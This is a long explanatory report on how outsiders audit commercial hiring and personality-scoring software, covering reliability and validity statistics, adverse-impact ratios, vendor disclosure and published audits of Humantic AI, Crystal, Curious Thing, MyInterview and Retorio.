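# Auditing Commercial Personality and Suitability Scoring Systems from Outside the Vendor

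## What do these systems score, and what can an outsider see?

Employers, universities and lenders buy software that scores people. This report calls the companies that build and sell the software vendors, and the organisations that use it deployers. The people scored usually have no dealings with the vendor and may not know that software scored them. Vendors rarely let outsiders see their models, their training data or the studies behind their claims. Public knowledge of how well the scores work therefore comes largely from audits, which are structured tests of a system's scores and of how people use them.

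Hiring products vary most. Their inputs include résumés, LinkedIn profiles, questionnaires, online games and recorded video interviews. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2021) reports that Traitify estimates personality with an image-based test, HireVue with games, and Cammio from video interviews. The output is a set of trait scores or a single "fit" score, which the employer uses to rank applicants or screen out those below a cutoff.

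Proctoring software takes in webcam video of a person sitting an exam, often with sound and a recording of the screen. It flags moments such as a glance away from the screen or a second face in the room, and some products combine the flags into a suspicion rating. University staff then decide whether to open a misconduct case.

Credit scoring uses records of past borrowing and repayment, and some lenders add other data, such as bank transactions. The score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to default. Lenders use it to approve or refuse a loan and to set the interest rate.

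These products differ in how easily anyone can check their scores against what happened. A lender eventually learns whether the applicants it approved repaid their loans, and an employer learns how its hires perform, but neither learns how the people it rejected would have done. A university may never find out whether a student the software flagged had cheated.

### From a score to a rejection

Kazim and colleagues note that hiring tools typically only screen candidates and that a manager makes the final decision. How much that decision matters depends on the number of applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at pymetrics, a vendor that screens people by how they play short online games.

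Suppose a woman applies for a warehouse job at a company that uses pymetrics. The employer sends her to the vendor's platform, where she plays 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and trust. The vendor has trained a model for this position, using at least 50 of the employer's current staff as examples of people to recommend and random profiles from its own database for comparison. The model scores her gameplay between 0 and 1. She gets 0.46, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the hiring manager sees "do not recommend".

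When pymetrics labels an applicant "do not recommend," the employer has not yet rejected her. But the average position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read, and on average 41.8% of applications got that label. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat it as a rejection. They are inferring what busy managers do, and the inference fits large applicant pools best. In earlier research they cite on smaller pools, applicants from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time. Pymetrics also keeps the applicant's gameplay results and reuses them if she applies for another job through its system within 330 days.

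How an employer uses a score matters as much as the score itself. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022), which audited the personality predictors Humantic AI and Crystal, describes two hypothetical employers. One interviews everyone with a match score above 90%, and the other ranks applicants by predicted "Steadiness" and keeps only the top 25. An applicant with the same profile at both could pass at one and fail at the other, and an auditor who sees only the scores would miss this.

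### Big Five and DiSC

"Steadiness" comes from DiSC, a behavioural test that rates people on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Psychologists have studied DiSC far less than the Big Five, a personality model that covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Some work psychologists accept the Big Five for hiring. Others doubt it, and Rhea and colleagues quote one group of critics who found the power of personality measures to predict job performance "often disappointingly low".

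Humantic AI and Crystal both give employers DiSC scores for job candidates, but the company that produces DiSC advises against using it to screen applicants. On the DiSC website, in *Is DiSC® a good tool for hiring?*, the company explains that DiSC describes a person's natural style of working, as an aid to teamwork and communication, and does not measure the skills or aptitudes that a job requires. The advice is also a sales pitch, since the company goes on to recommend a different product, PXT Select, but a seller has little reason to understate what its own test can do.

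### Reliability and validity

An employer who relies on a personality score accepts two separate claims about validity, that the test measures the trait it names and that the trait predicts job performance. For example, a test could measure extraversion perfectly and still not help an employer choose accountants.

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes the three kinds of evidence for validity that US regulators recognise. Criterion evidence shows that scores correlate with a job outcome, such as sales. Content evidence shows that the test resembles the work, as a coding exercise does for a programmer. Construct evidence shows that the test measures a characteristic the job needs, such as leadership.

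Reliability is the consistency of a measurement when something that should not matter changes. Psychologists usually report it as a correlation between two sets of scores for the same people. Test-retest reliability compares scores from different times, parallel-forms reliability compares scores from equivalent versions of a test, and cross-situational consistency compares scores from different settings. All three also apply to software. A résumé should get the same score in March and in May, and as a PDF or as plain text. If the vendor treats résumés and LinkedIn profiles as interchangeable, the two should produce similar scores for the same person. Software auditors often use the term stability, meaning that small or irrelevant changes in the input cause only small changes in the score.

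Rhea and colleagues take their thresholds for consistency from the psychometricians Nunnally and Bernstein, who consider a correlation of 0.80 adequate for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as hiring, Nunnally and Bernstein set 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the desirable standard.

Classical test theory explains why a score cannot be valid without being reliable. It treats an observed score X as a true score T plus random error E. Reliability, r, is the share of the variation in X that comes from T:

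r = Var(T) / Var(X)

If the error in a test's scores is unrelated to job performance, the correlation between the scores and performance cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.49 can therefore have a correlation with performance of at most 0.7, and a test that is pure noise cannot correlate with it at all.

A reliable score is not necessarily valid. A program that rated extraversion by counting the letters in an applicant's surname would give the same score every day and in every file format, but the score would be worthless as a measure of extraversion. An outsider who sees a score change when only the file format has changed therefore has evidence against its validity. If the score stays the same, it may or may not be valid, and the auditor needs outcome data, which the deployer holds, to test it further.

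### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A valid test can still pass one group far more often than another, and auditors measure this separately. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning a gap large enough to draw scrutiny. Following the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, Bommasani and colleagues also require the gap to be statistically significant.

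Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software passes 100 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The standard test for a difference between two proportions gives a z-value of about 3.3, well above the usual threshold of 1.96, so the result counts as adverse impact. If the numbers were ten times smaller, with 10 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women passing, the ratio would still be 0.6, but z would fall to about 1.0, and chance could easily explain the gap. A low ratio at a small employer can therefore be too little evidence to show adverse impact.

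The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, whose legal standing is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civil service, has since removed references to them from its regulations. The EEOC has sent its own proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Auditors can still use the ratio, since it requires only the number of applicants and the number who passed in each group.

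### What vendors disclose

Vendors could answer many of these questions by publishing their validation studies. Raghavan and colleagues checked how many did. They started with 322 recruitment companies and narrowed the list to 18 that sold algorithmic assessments for screening applicants. In April 2019 they searched each company's website exhaustively, including white papers and webinars.

The 18 vendor websites contained little about validation. Thirteen had nothing on the subject, and two more claimed that validation had taken place but gave no details. The best vendor on this point, Good&Co, published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questionnaire but nothing comparable for the algorithm that recommended candidates on "culture fit". Fifteen vendors at least mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact in their own products, and three named the four-fifths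 rule.

The law helps explain the imbalance. The Uniform Guidelines require an employer to validate a test only if the test has an adverse impact. If a vendor keeps every group's ratio above 0.8, its clients therefore have no legal duty to show that the test works, and Raghavan and colleagues argue that validation then becomes a business decision. They also caution that company websites show only what the companies chose to publish, and that vendors may have done more in private.

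More recent work suggests that little has changed, although it does not repeat the 2019 count. Simpson, Ermovick and Sloane (2025), in *Human Resource Management and AI*, built a public index of 113 recruiting products from the vendors' websites, guided by more than 100 interviews with recruiters, other personnel staff and developers. Company statements were often the only source of information about what the AI in a product was. For an initial ten products, some websites named the technology, such as a "ChatGPT wrapper", but often did not make clear what it did. One former recruiter told Simpson and colleagues that users of such a tool have "no calibration of whether it's working the way it should".

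Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed the research literature and concluded that independent evidence for vendors' claims about reducing bias remains limited and that independent audits are rare. In the trade press, ERE's *What Happens to AI Hiring When the Uniform Guidelines Disappear?* (2026) describes vendors that often market tools as "predictive" without publishing evidence of validity for particular roles. These are general judgements, and a new count of vend

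websites would better show how much disclosure has changed since 2019.

### What each kind of access can show

When vendors do not publish details of their systems, what an audit can find depends on the auditor's access. The vendor's own employees carry out internal audits. In a cooperative audit, the vendor gives outsiders access, often under contract, and sometimes pays them. An external audit does not depend on the vendor's cooperation and often relies on black-box access, which means auditors can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model. Auditors may also obtain records of real decisions, and regulators and courts can compel a company to hand over evidence.

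| Access | What the auditor works with | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Model, training data, validation files | Why a fault arises and whether a fix works | A result that outsiders can check |
| Cooperative | Whatever the vendor agrees to open | Whether the vendor's methods match its claims | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| External black-box | Test inputs and the resulting scores | Unstable scores; unequal scores for matched inputs | Why scores move; what happens to real applicants |
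| Records | Scores or decisions for real people | Selection rates and impact ratios in actual use | The effect of changing one input, unless the model is available too |
| Compelled | Documents, data and testimony under legal order | Internal studies and defects the company knew about | Anything the order leaves out; much may stay confidential |

With black-box access, an auditor can run a perturbation study, changing one feature of an input while holding the rest fixed and measuring how the score changes. A sock-puppet audit tests how a live system treats invented people or accounts. Bommasani and colleagues point out that an auditor using invented applicants can see which ones get a reply from the employer, but not whether an algorithm or a person made the choice. Records show what happened to real people, but they also have gaps. In the pymetrics data, only 40.2% of applicants had reported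 their race.

Vendors also have a limited view of these systems. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single company in a hiring system can audit all of it, because one firm may supply the résumé parser and another the ranking model, while the employer sets the cut-off. A parser that shows no bias on its own can contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking model and cut-off. Raghavan and colleagues found that some vendors of video assessments bought their facial analysis from specialists such as Affectiva and lacked the means to examine it thoroughly.

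University researchers wrote most of the studies named so far, sometimes with journalists. Hilke Schellmann, for example, a reporter who teaches at New York University, worked on the audit by Rhea and colleagues. Among civil society groups, Upturn has surveyed hiring technology, and the American Civil Liberties Union keeps a database of the bias audits that New York City requires under its Local Law 144. That law has also created work for paid auditors. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025) gives the auditing firm's opinion on bias testing by the vendor Harver. It groups its findings under disparate impact, governance and risk assessment, with no heading for whether the scores predict job performance. Regulators are less likely to depend on vendors, since they can demand evidence.

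Researchers who need a vendor's data have to negotiate for it. For their study of pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues reached an agreement that gave the company no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. In return, they accepted non-disclosure terms on proprietary information, and their access to the data ended on 31 December 2025.

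## How does changing a résumé's format test a personality score?

Auditors who have no agreement with a vendor can sometimes buy a subscription like any other customer. Rhea and colleagues did this to audit Humantic AI and Crystal, which predict an applicant's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. They spent $2,250 on nine months of Humantic AI and $753.82 on Crystal, and ran their tests between 23 November 2020 and 16 September 2021. Their audit is the fullest published perturbation study of a hiring product. Both vendors have had five years to change their software, so the results describe the products as they were then.

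An auditor can submit the same résumé as a PDF and as plain text and check whether the scores match. This doesn't require knowing the applicant's actual personality or how the model works, which helped in auditing Humantic AI and Crystal because both vendors had disclosed little. Humantic AI claimed 80 to 100% accuracy and Crystal claimed 80%, but neither published its validation method or results.

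Rhea and colleagues chose Humantic AI and Crystal partly for convenience. Both products gave numerical scores, accepted several kinds of input, and worked from text, which an auditor can alter one feature at a time more easily than a recorded interview. Both also had large customers. Humantic AI listed Apple, PayPal and McKinsey, and Crystal claimed 90% of the Fortune 500 as customers, though neither company separated hiring from other uses such as sales.

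### From the vendor's assumptions to altered résumés

The method has eight steps:

1. Describe how employers use the system, what goes into it and what comes out.
2. Identify what the vendor assumes about the stability of its scores.
3. Turn those assumptions into facets, meaning things that can differ between two measurements of the same person, such as the file format.
4. Collect data that resemble what the system scores in practice.
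5. Alter one facet at a time and hold the rest as constant as possible. Each altered set of inputs is a treatment.
6. Choose the statistics and the pass marks.
7. Submit the original and altered inputs and record the scores.
8. Calculate how far the scores moved for each facet.

The assumptions in step 2 came from how the products worked. Both let employers rank applicants in one list even when some scores came from résumés and others from LinkedIn, which makes sense only if the two sources give comparable scores. Both also compared scores from different months, and neither told customers how long a score stayed valid. Rhea and colleagues therefore inferred that the vendors assumed scores stay stable across file types and other irrelevant differences, across sources the vendor treats as interchangeable, and over time. These three assumptions match the three forms of reliability that psychologists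 measure with parallel forms, different settings and retests.

The audit tested the vendors' products against assumptions that those products relied on, so a vendor could not dismiss the results by defending personality testing in general. The audit took no position on whether personality is a meaningful thing to measure or predicts job performance.

The team derived five facets from the three assumptions: the résumé's file format, the source (résumé, LinkedIn or Twitter), the presence of a LinkedIn address in the résumé, the date the software scored the input, and the date the person wrote it. They recruited 94 New York University graduate students in data science, engineering and mathematics, of whom 89 supplied résumés, 92 LinkedIn addresses and 32 Twitter accounts. In return, the students could see their own personality profiles.

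The team then made several versions of each résumé. Crystal accepted PDF and plain text, so they compared those. Humantic AI accepted PDF and Word files, and for most tests of that system the team first removed names, contact details and social media links from the résumés. They tested the effect of a LinkedIn address by inserting one at the top of the stripped résumé.

Rhea and colleagues also published their code as an open-source library, with the anonymised data. One part of the library represents the scoring system, either as a record of scores already collected or as a model the auditor can run. Another part generates the altered inputs, and a third compares the scores. An auditor can add a random guesser as a baseline, because changing a file format should move a real system's scores less than replacing them with random ones would. The library automates the calculations, but the team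 had to decide by hand which changes should not affect the scores, and someone auditing a different product would have to do the same.

### Measuring how far the scores move

The main statistic was Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well two rankings of the same people agree. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, and 0 means no relationship. If d is the difference between a person's two ranks and n is the number of people, then, when there are no ties:

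ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose software ranks five candidates 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from their PDFs and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 from plain text. Four candidates move one place, so Σd² is 4 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. An employer with one interview to offer would call a different person depending on the file format. This correlation is below both Nunnally and Bernstein's minimum of 0.90 and their desirable 0.95. If just the top two candidates had swapped places, it would have been exactly 0.90.

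Rhea and colleagues preferred rank correlation to the more common Pearson correlation because Crystal's scores were clustered. Many students scored between 20 and 30 for Steadiness, and many between 55 and 65, but nobody scored between 40 and 50.

A rank correlation can't detect a shift that affects everyone equally. If switching to plain text raised everyone's Extraversion by two points, the order would stay the same and ρ would be 1, yet applicants who sent plain text would have an advantage over those who sent PDFs. To detect such shifts, the team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in applicants' scores by size, ignoring direction, and then adds up the ranks of the increases and decreases separately. If the format has no systematic effect, the two sums should be similar. If all ten scores in a group of ten rise, the probability of so lopsided a result by chance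 is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.002.

The third measure, L1 distance, adds up the absolute changes across all of a person's traits. Crystal divides 100 points among the four DiSC traits. If an applicant's profile goes from 5, 10, 25, 60 to 5, 10, 60, 25, the L1 distance is 35 + 35 = 70. Dividing by the largest possible distance, 200, gives a normalised change of 0.35. Humantic AI scores each trait from 0 to 10, so the team divided the distance across its four DiSC traits by 40.

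Running many tests produces false alarms. The team planned 20 Wilcoxon tests for Crystal and 99 for Humantic AI, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, about five of the 99 would come out positive even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 for Crystal and about 0.0005 for Humantic AI. Because this guards well against false alarms but can miss real effects in a small sample, the team also used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with k × 0.05 divided by the number of tests. This allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the positive results.

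They did not test the correlations for significance. A correlation of 0.4 can differ significantly from zero and still be too low to show that a score is reliable.

### What changed the scores

The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across traits for each comparison. The gaps come from the dates when Rhea and colleagues ran each set of inputs.

| Comparison | System | People | Correlations | Gap between runs |
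|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF and plain-text résumé | Crystal | 89 | 0.822 to 0.918 | About 2½ to 4 months |
| PDF and Word résumé | Humantic AI | 89 | 0.982 to 0.998 | Minutes |
| Résumé with and without LinkedIn address | Humantic AI | 86 | 0.077 to 0.688 | About 2 weeks |
| Résumé and LinkedIn | Crystal | 86 | 0.233 to 0.526 | Same day |
| Stripped résumé and LinkedIn | Humantic AI | 84 | 0.090 to 0.394 | About 2 to 4 months |
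| Same résumé, a month later | Crystal | 89 | 1.000 | 31 days |
| Same résumé, a month later | Humantic AI | 89 | 0.962 to 0.998 | 31 days |
| Same person's LinkedIn, months later | Crystal | 89 | 0.531 to 0.868 | 8 to 10 months |
| Same person's LinkedIn, months later | Humantic AI | 88 | 0.225 to 0.768 | 7 to 9 months |

When the file format changed, Crystal fell below the 0.90 minimum for Dominance and Influence. It met the minimum for Steadiness and Conscientiousness but fell short of 0.95. Some individual scores changed a lot because of the clumps. Two students scored about 30 for Steadiness from plain text and about 60 from a PDF, while two others scored about twice as high from plain text as from a PDF. Humantic AI easily passed the same test.

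Humantic AI's scores changed far more when the team added a LinkedIn address to the résumés. Extraversion scores with and without the link had a correlation of 0.077, so the two rankings had almost nothing in common. Median Extraversion also rose from 4.14 to 6.38 out of 10, and median Dominance fell from 6.90 to 5.65. An employer who ranked applicants by Extraversion would have favoured those who included the link.

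Neither product gave consistent rankings from résumés and LinkedIn profiles. Rhea and colleagues report that Crystal's scores did not shift significantly as a group in any comparison. But their p-value for Influence between résumés and LinkedIn profiles is 0.0012, below their significance cut-off of 0.0025. This exception makes little practical difference because the median Influence score was 10 in every Crystal run.

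Scores changed little or not at all when the input stayed the same. Crystal returned identical results for the same text résumés, both immediately and a month later. When the team submitted the same résumés to Humantic AI twice in a row, the largest change in any student's DiSC profile was 0.5% of the maximum. Rhea and colleagues treat even this as a serious fault because auditors need reproducible results, but an employer would hardly notice it. An employer also wouldn't notice the change in Humantic AI's median Openness after 31 days, from 6.15 to 6.13, although it was statistically significant and the audit's summary counts it as a failure.

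The LinkedIn comparisons over seven to ten months are harder to interpret because students may have rewritten their profiles in that time, and the vendors may have updated their models. Humantic AI's Twitter scores did not change over seven to nine months for any of the 21 students who had them. Rhea and colleagues count that as stability, but Humantic AI could also have stored the first result and returned it again. The audit did not test that possibility.

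### Email addresses and the opt-out

Humantic AI's scores were sensitive to a LinkedIn address in a résumé because the system drew on the LinkedIn page itself. Early in the audit, the team noticed that a résumé containing the address often got the same personality profile as the page. To find out why, they submitted a résumé that contained both an email address and a LinkedIn address, using their own accounts to protect the students' privacy. They then submitted a PDF that was blank except for the email address. Humantic AI gave it the same personality scores as the résumé, and the profile displayed a name, photo and work history that appeared only on LinkedIn.

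The software had stored a connection between the two addresses and applied it whenever the email address reappeared, however different the new résumé was. The email address did not have to belong to the applicant. One student had listed contact details for references, and Humantic AI connected a referee's email address to the student's LinkedIn profile. If that referee had later applied for a job through Humantic AI, the employer could have received the student's personality scores.

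The connection also worked in the other direction. After creating a connection, the team submitted a résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial", and the score for the connected LinkedIn profile changed.

This is a problem for auditors as well as applicants, because a perturbation study assumes that one submission does not affect the next. The team therefore removed identifying details from the résumés in its later Humantic AI tests. This also kept the students' real email addresses from being attached to altered résumés in a system employers were using. The team saw no such connections in Crystal.

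Humantic AI's website let people request to opt out by entering an email address, username, LinkedIn address or phone number. Rhea and colleagues tried this with several kinds of participant information. The old scores stayed on the dashboard, and a new Humantic AI account could still generate fresh ones. The software also produced profiles from LinkedIn pages that their owners had deactivated. The team suggests that the failed opt-out may have violated the right to delete under California's consumer privacy law.

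### Could timing explain the results?

The team tried to vary one thing at a time but did not always succeed. In their conference paper on the same audit, *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) explain that they discovered the stored connections only after their first experiments, when they could no longer feasibly repeat everything. Some comparisons therefore combine a change in the input with a delay during which the vendor could have updated its model.

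The delay between scoring runs weakens the finding about PDFs and plain text. Crystal scored the PDFs between late November 2020 and mid-January 2021, and the text versions around 1 April. The team argues that the delay did not matter, because Crystal gave the text résumés identical scores again a month later. But that check covers only April. If Crystal had updated its model in February or March, the scores would have changed in much the same way, and the audit could not have distinguished the effect of the update from that of the format. Crystal's median scores barely moved between runs, which is evidence against a major overhaul, but a smaller update remains possible.

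Either explanation is bad for an employer. If an update caused the change, Crystal's January scores were not comparable with its April scores, and the company did not disclose when it updated its models. Still, showing that the file format itself changes the score would require scoring both versions on the same day.

The timing of the LinkedIn address test is less of a concern than the paper suggests. It says the two sets of résumés were scored about four months apart, but its run dates put the gap at about two weeks. Humantic AI also scored the résumés without the address twice, in late March and late April, before and after the run with the address. Those two sets of scores correlated at 0.962 or higher, so a change in the model could explain the result only if it had appeared and disappeared within a month.

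Crystal's comparison of résumés with LinkedIn profiles is the cleanest, because Crystal scored both on the same day, within two weeks of each student submitting a résumé. For Humantic AI, the team avoided the delay by using the students' original résumés, which it had run at the same time as their LinkedIn profiles. The correlations between the résumé and LinkedIn scores ranged from 0.177 to 0.712. However, 57 of the 84 résumés included a LinkedIn address, so in many cases both scores probably came from the LinkedIn profile. Among the 27 students whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn, the correlations ranged from −0.310 to 0.297. The group is small, but even for the highest correlation, an approximate 95% confidence interval reaches only about 0.6.

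### How much can an unreliable score predict?

Rhea and colleagues conclude that neither product is valid for high-stakes decisions. They infer this from the instability of the scores, and that inference depends on the relationship between reliability and validity.

X, T and r are again the observed score, the true score and the reliability. Let Y be something the score should predict, such as job performance. If the error in X is unrelated to Y, then X and Y vary together only through T. The error still widens the spread of X, and this dilutes the correlation:

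corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √r

No correlation can exceed 1, so corr(X, Y) can be at most √r.

An auditor cannot observe T, so they have to estimate r by comparing two scores for the same person. The correlation between the two scores equals r if both reflect the same true score, their errors are unrelated, and they are equally noisy. Two file formats of one résumé plausibly meet the first condition because the words are identical. Crystal's lowest correlation on the file-format test was 0.822, so validity can be at most √0.822, or about 0.91, which rules out almost nothing. The result therefore shows that Crystal treated some individuals arbitrarily, but it is little evidence of whether the scores could predict anything on average.

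The correlation between Crystal's résumé and LinkedIn scores for Dominance was 0.233, which would lower the ceiling to 0.48. But it is much more doubtful here that the two sources measure the same thing equally reliably. People write a résumé for employers and a LinkedIn profile for a wider public, so the two may reveal different sides of them. One source may also be noisier than the other. If both reflect the same true score but have different reliabilities, r₁ and r₂, the correlation between their scores is √(r₁r₂). A correlation of 0.233 then means that at least one source has a reliability of 0.233 or less. The LinkedIn scores could be highly reliable and the résumé scores close to worthless, or the reverse.

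Without any of these conditions, the correlation sets a looser limit. Two scores that correlate at 0.233 cannot both correlate above √((1 + 0.233) / 2), or about 0.79, with the same third quantity. Most of the drop from 0.79 to 0.48 therefore comes from assuming those conditions.

The vendors, however, ranked résumé scores and LinkedIn scores in one list, which treats the two as comparable. Either at least one of the scores measures the trait badly, or the two measure different things. An employer should not have used the combined ranking in either case, and to that extent the conclusion of Rhea and colleagues stands. Their data do not show whether a Crystal score was related to personality when it came from a single source used in the same way for every applicant.

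Stability tests can also catch random scoring, which a bias audit would miss. A program that gave out scores at random would pass about the same share of every group, so its impact ratios would be close to 1. In ADM+S Centre's *AI personality tests for hiring are here. Now what?* (2024), Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who worked on the audit, argued that people should pay attention to whether these tools are valid and useful as well as whether they discriminate.

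### The sample and the untested scores

All 94 participants were graduate students in technical fields at one university, with an average age of 26. A narrow sample can make a test look less reliable than it is. Suppose true scores in the general population have a variance of 9 and the error has a variance of 1, so reliability is 9/10, or 0.90. In a group of similar people, true scores might have a variance of only 3. With the same error, reliability falls to 3/4, or 0.75.

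Rhea and colleagues chose similar people because applicants for the same job tend to resemble one another. Reliability within such a group is the relevant figure for an employer hiring data scientists, but the correlations could be higher or lower for a retailer hiring cashiers.

The audit also left out some of what employers see. Crystal gives a "job fit" score and Humantic AI a "match score", both of which compare the applicant with an employer-defined ideal. The team did not know how employers set those ideals or their cut-offs, so it tested only the underlying traits. Combining several traits could cancel out some of the instability, while a strict cut-off could turn a small change into a rejection. The audit also did not examine the personality descriptions that both products write, which may influence a hiring manager more than the numbers do. It did not count cases in which Humantic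 AI failed to produce a profile, as happened for 11 of the 32 Twitter accounts.

### Humantic AI's offer to collaborate

One week into the audit, Humantic AI's staff worked out what the researchers were doing and proposed working together. The researchers declined because they wanted to avoid conflicts of interest and stay free to criticise the product.

In return, Rhea and colleagues gave up possible access to the company's training data and to its model's features and parameters. Such access might have answered questions that the tests left open. For instance, the company's engineers could have explained why Humantic AI sometimes scored the same résumé differently twice in a row. The researchers suspected that the model either had some randomness or updated itself after each prediction. A record of updates would also have resolved the doubts about timing for Humantic AI, though not for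 Crystal.

Humantic AI knew about the audit during nearly all of the tests of its product, so it could have treated the auditors' account differently. The researchers saw no sign that it had done so but could not rule it out. If the company had improved the product for them, ordinary customers would have been getting worse results than the audit found. That possibility does not undermine the failures, but it casts some doubt on the tests that Humantic AI passed, such as the one on file formats.

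### Since the audit

Neither vendor appears to have published a reply. On an undated page of its website, Humantic AI calls the idea that people might game its scores "still mostly a theoretical construct". It argues that its software relies on hundreds of factors, so a person who spent years trying to use fewer pronouns might change a score by less than 1%. In 2021, the audit's researchers found much easier ways to change scores. They altered one by submitting a résumé with a few loaded words, and moved the median Extraversion score by more than two points by adding a link. The company may have fixed both problems since.

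Repeating the audit on the current versions of the systems would be cheap, because the subscriptions cost about $3,000 in total and the code is public. Scoring every version of a résumé on the same day would remove the original audit's main weakness.

Other software that infers personality from text has done better. Kansas State University's website (K-State, 2023) described a study that trained an AI to predict people's self-reported personality from their chat responses. The AI's scores were consistent and similar to the self-reports. In some analyses, such as using extraversion to predict college grades, they added predictive power beyond the self-reports. The researchers had asked people questions and checked the software against an established measure, whereas Humantic AI and Crystal drew their scores from documents written for other purposes. The failures Rhea and colleagues found therefore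 apply to two products at a particular time, and an employer considering a different product would need to test it separately.

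## Do video and voice interview scores measure personality?

A score can be repeatable and still be wrong. In 2021, Hilke Schellmann, the reporter who worked on the audit of Humantic AI and Crystal, tested interview software for MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found*. Curious Thing, whose software interviews applicants by phone, rated her English at 8.5 out of 9 after an ordinary interview. She then retook the interview and answered every question by reading aloud in German from the Wikipedia entry on psychometrics. The software rated her English at 6 out of 9, and gave her the same score when she repeated the interview.

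### Answers in German

Schellmann and her colleagues had posted a fake job for an office administrator on Curious Thing and on MyInterview, which scores the Big Five from video interviews. They chose the traits of an ideal candidate, and Schellmann applied. When she read the German text to MyInterview, it transcribed her words as English nonsense beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up". It still produced a personality profile and rated her a 73% match for the job, placing her in the top half of the people the reporters had asked to apply.

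Han Xu, a co-founder of Curious Thing, replied that this was the first test of the system in German and called it "an extremely valuable data point". Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said the software had inferred her traits from her voice, not her words. That would explain how nonsense could produce a profile, but it would also mean the score depended on intonation. Fred Oswald, a professor of organisational psychology at Rice University, told MIT Technology Review that employers should not use intonation as hiring data.

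If a vendor claims that its score measures competence in English, one applicant who scores 6 out of 9 without speaking English is a counterexample that shows the claim can fail badly. But these trials can't be used to estimate an error rate, which would require a representative sample of applicants and an independent measure of their English. Schellmann was one speaker reading one text. Even if her two German interviews had been a random sample, two failures out of two would be consistent with any failure rate above about 16%. Few real applicants answer in German anyway, so employers mainly need to know how often the software misjudges people who answer in English.

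The results are not conclusive against the vendors. Curious Thing scored Schellmann 2.5 points lower in German than in English, so its software registered some difference. The article gives no English score for her from MyInterview to compare with the 73%.

### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, ran a larger test in 2021 on Retorio, a Munich vendor whose software scores the Big Five from short videos. *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), the broadcaster's handbook for journalists, describes the design. The broadcaster's data team produced several hundred clips, changing one factor at a time. In some, an actress answered interview questions in different outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. For others, video producers edited recordings of a diverse group of people.

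The edited clips are better evidence because editing the background of a finished recording leaves the person's behaviour unchanged. An actress can't repeat a performance exactly, so when she put on glasses, a slightly broader smile rather than the glasses could have changed her score.

Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reported that the actress scored lower on conscientiousness with glasses and much lower on neuroticism with a headscarf. When the team darkened a video of a Black woman, her agreeableness score fell and her neuroticism score rose. An Asian man scored much higher on conscientiousness and much lower on neuroticism with art or a bookshelf behind him than with a plain background. Changes to the audio had little effect, although the developers had said the software also analysed voice and language.

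The journalists used several hundred clips, enough to show that the effects were not confined to one odd recording. But they chose the people and the alterations themselves, so the test does not measure what share of Retorio's real applicants received a misleading score. The results also describe the product as it was in 2021. HireVue, a larger vendor, stopped analysing visual data that year but still analyses applicants' audio, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Digital Bouncers*.

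Retorio did not dispute that appearance mattered, replying that these factors count "just like in a normal job interview". Its co-founder Christoph Hohenberger told MIT Technology Review that he did not know the details of the journalists' method, and that Retorio was "an assisting tool" and not an automatic filter. At least one customer used it that way. Mark Gray, who hired for a Danish property company, invited most candidates to a Retorio interview regardless of how they had come across in a screening call, and treated the result as one of many data points. However, Retorio's *Video recruitment done right*, an undated product page, advertises "pre-screening made easy", and an employer who screens with the scores gives them much more weight than Gray did.

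### Whose view of the applicant?

Whether the bookshelf effect is an error depends on what the vendor claims the score measures. *Assessment of Personality Dimensions Across Situations Using Conversational Speech* (2025) explains that researchers distinguish automatic personality recognition, which predicts how people describe themselves in a questionnaire, from automatic personality perception, which predicts how other people see them.

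Retorio's software learned to predict how observers rate people in short video clips. According to Retorio's document on its behavioural model, more than 2,500 assessors supplied the ratings, and the dataset covers more than 12,000 people. If strangers think a man looks more conscientious in front of a bookshelf, software that raises his score predicts their impression correctly, even though the bookshelf doesn't make him more conscientious.

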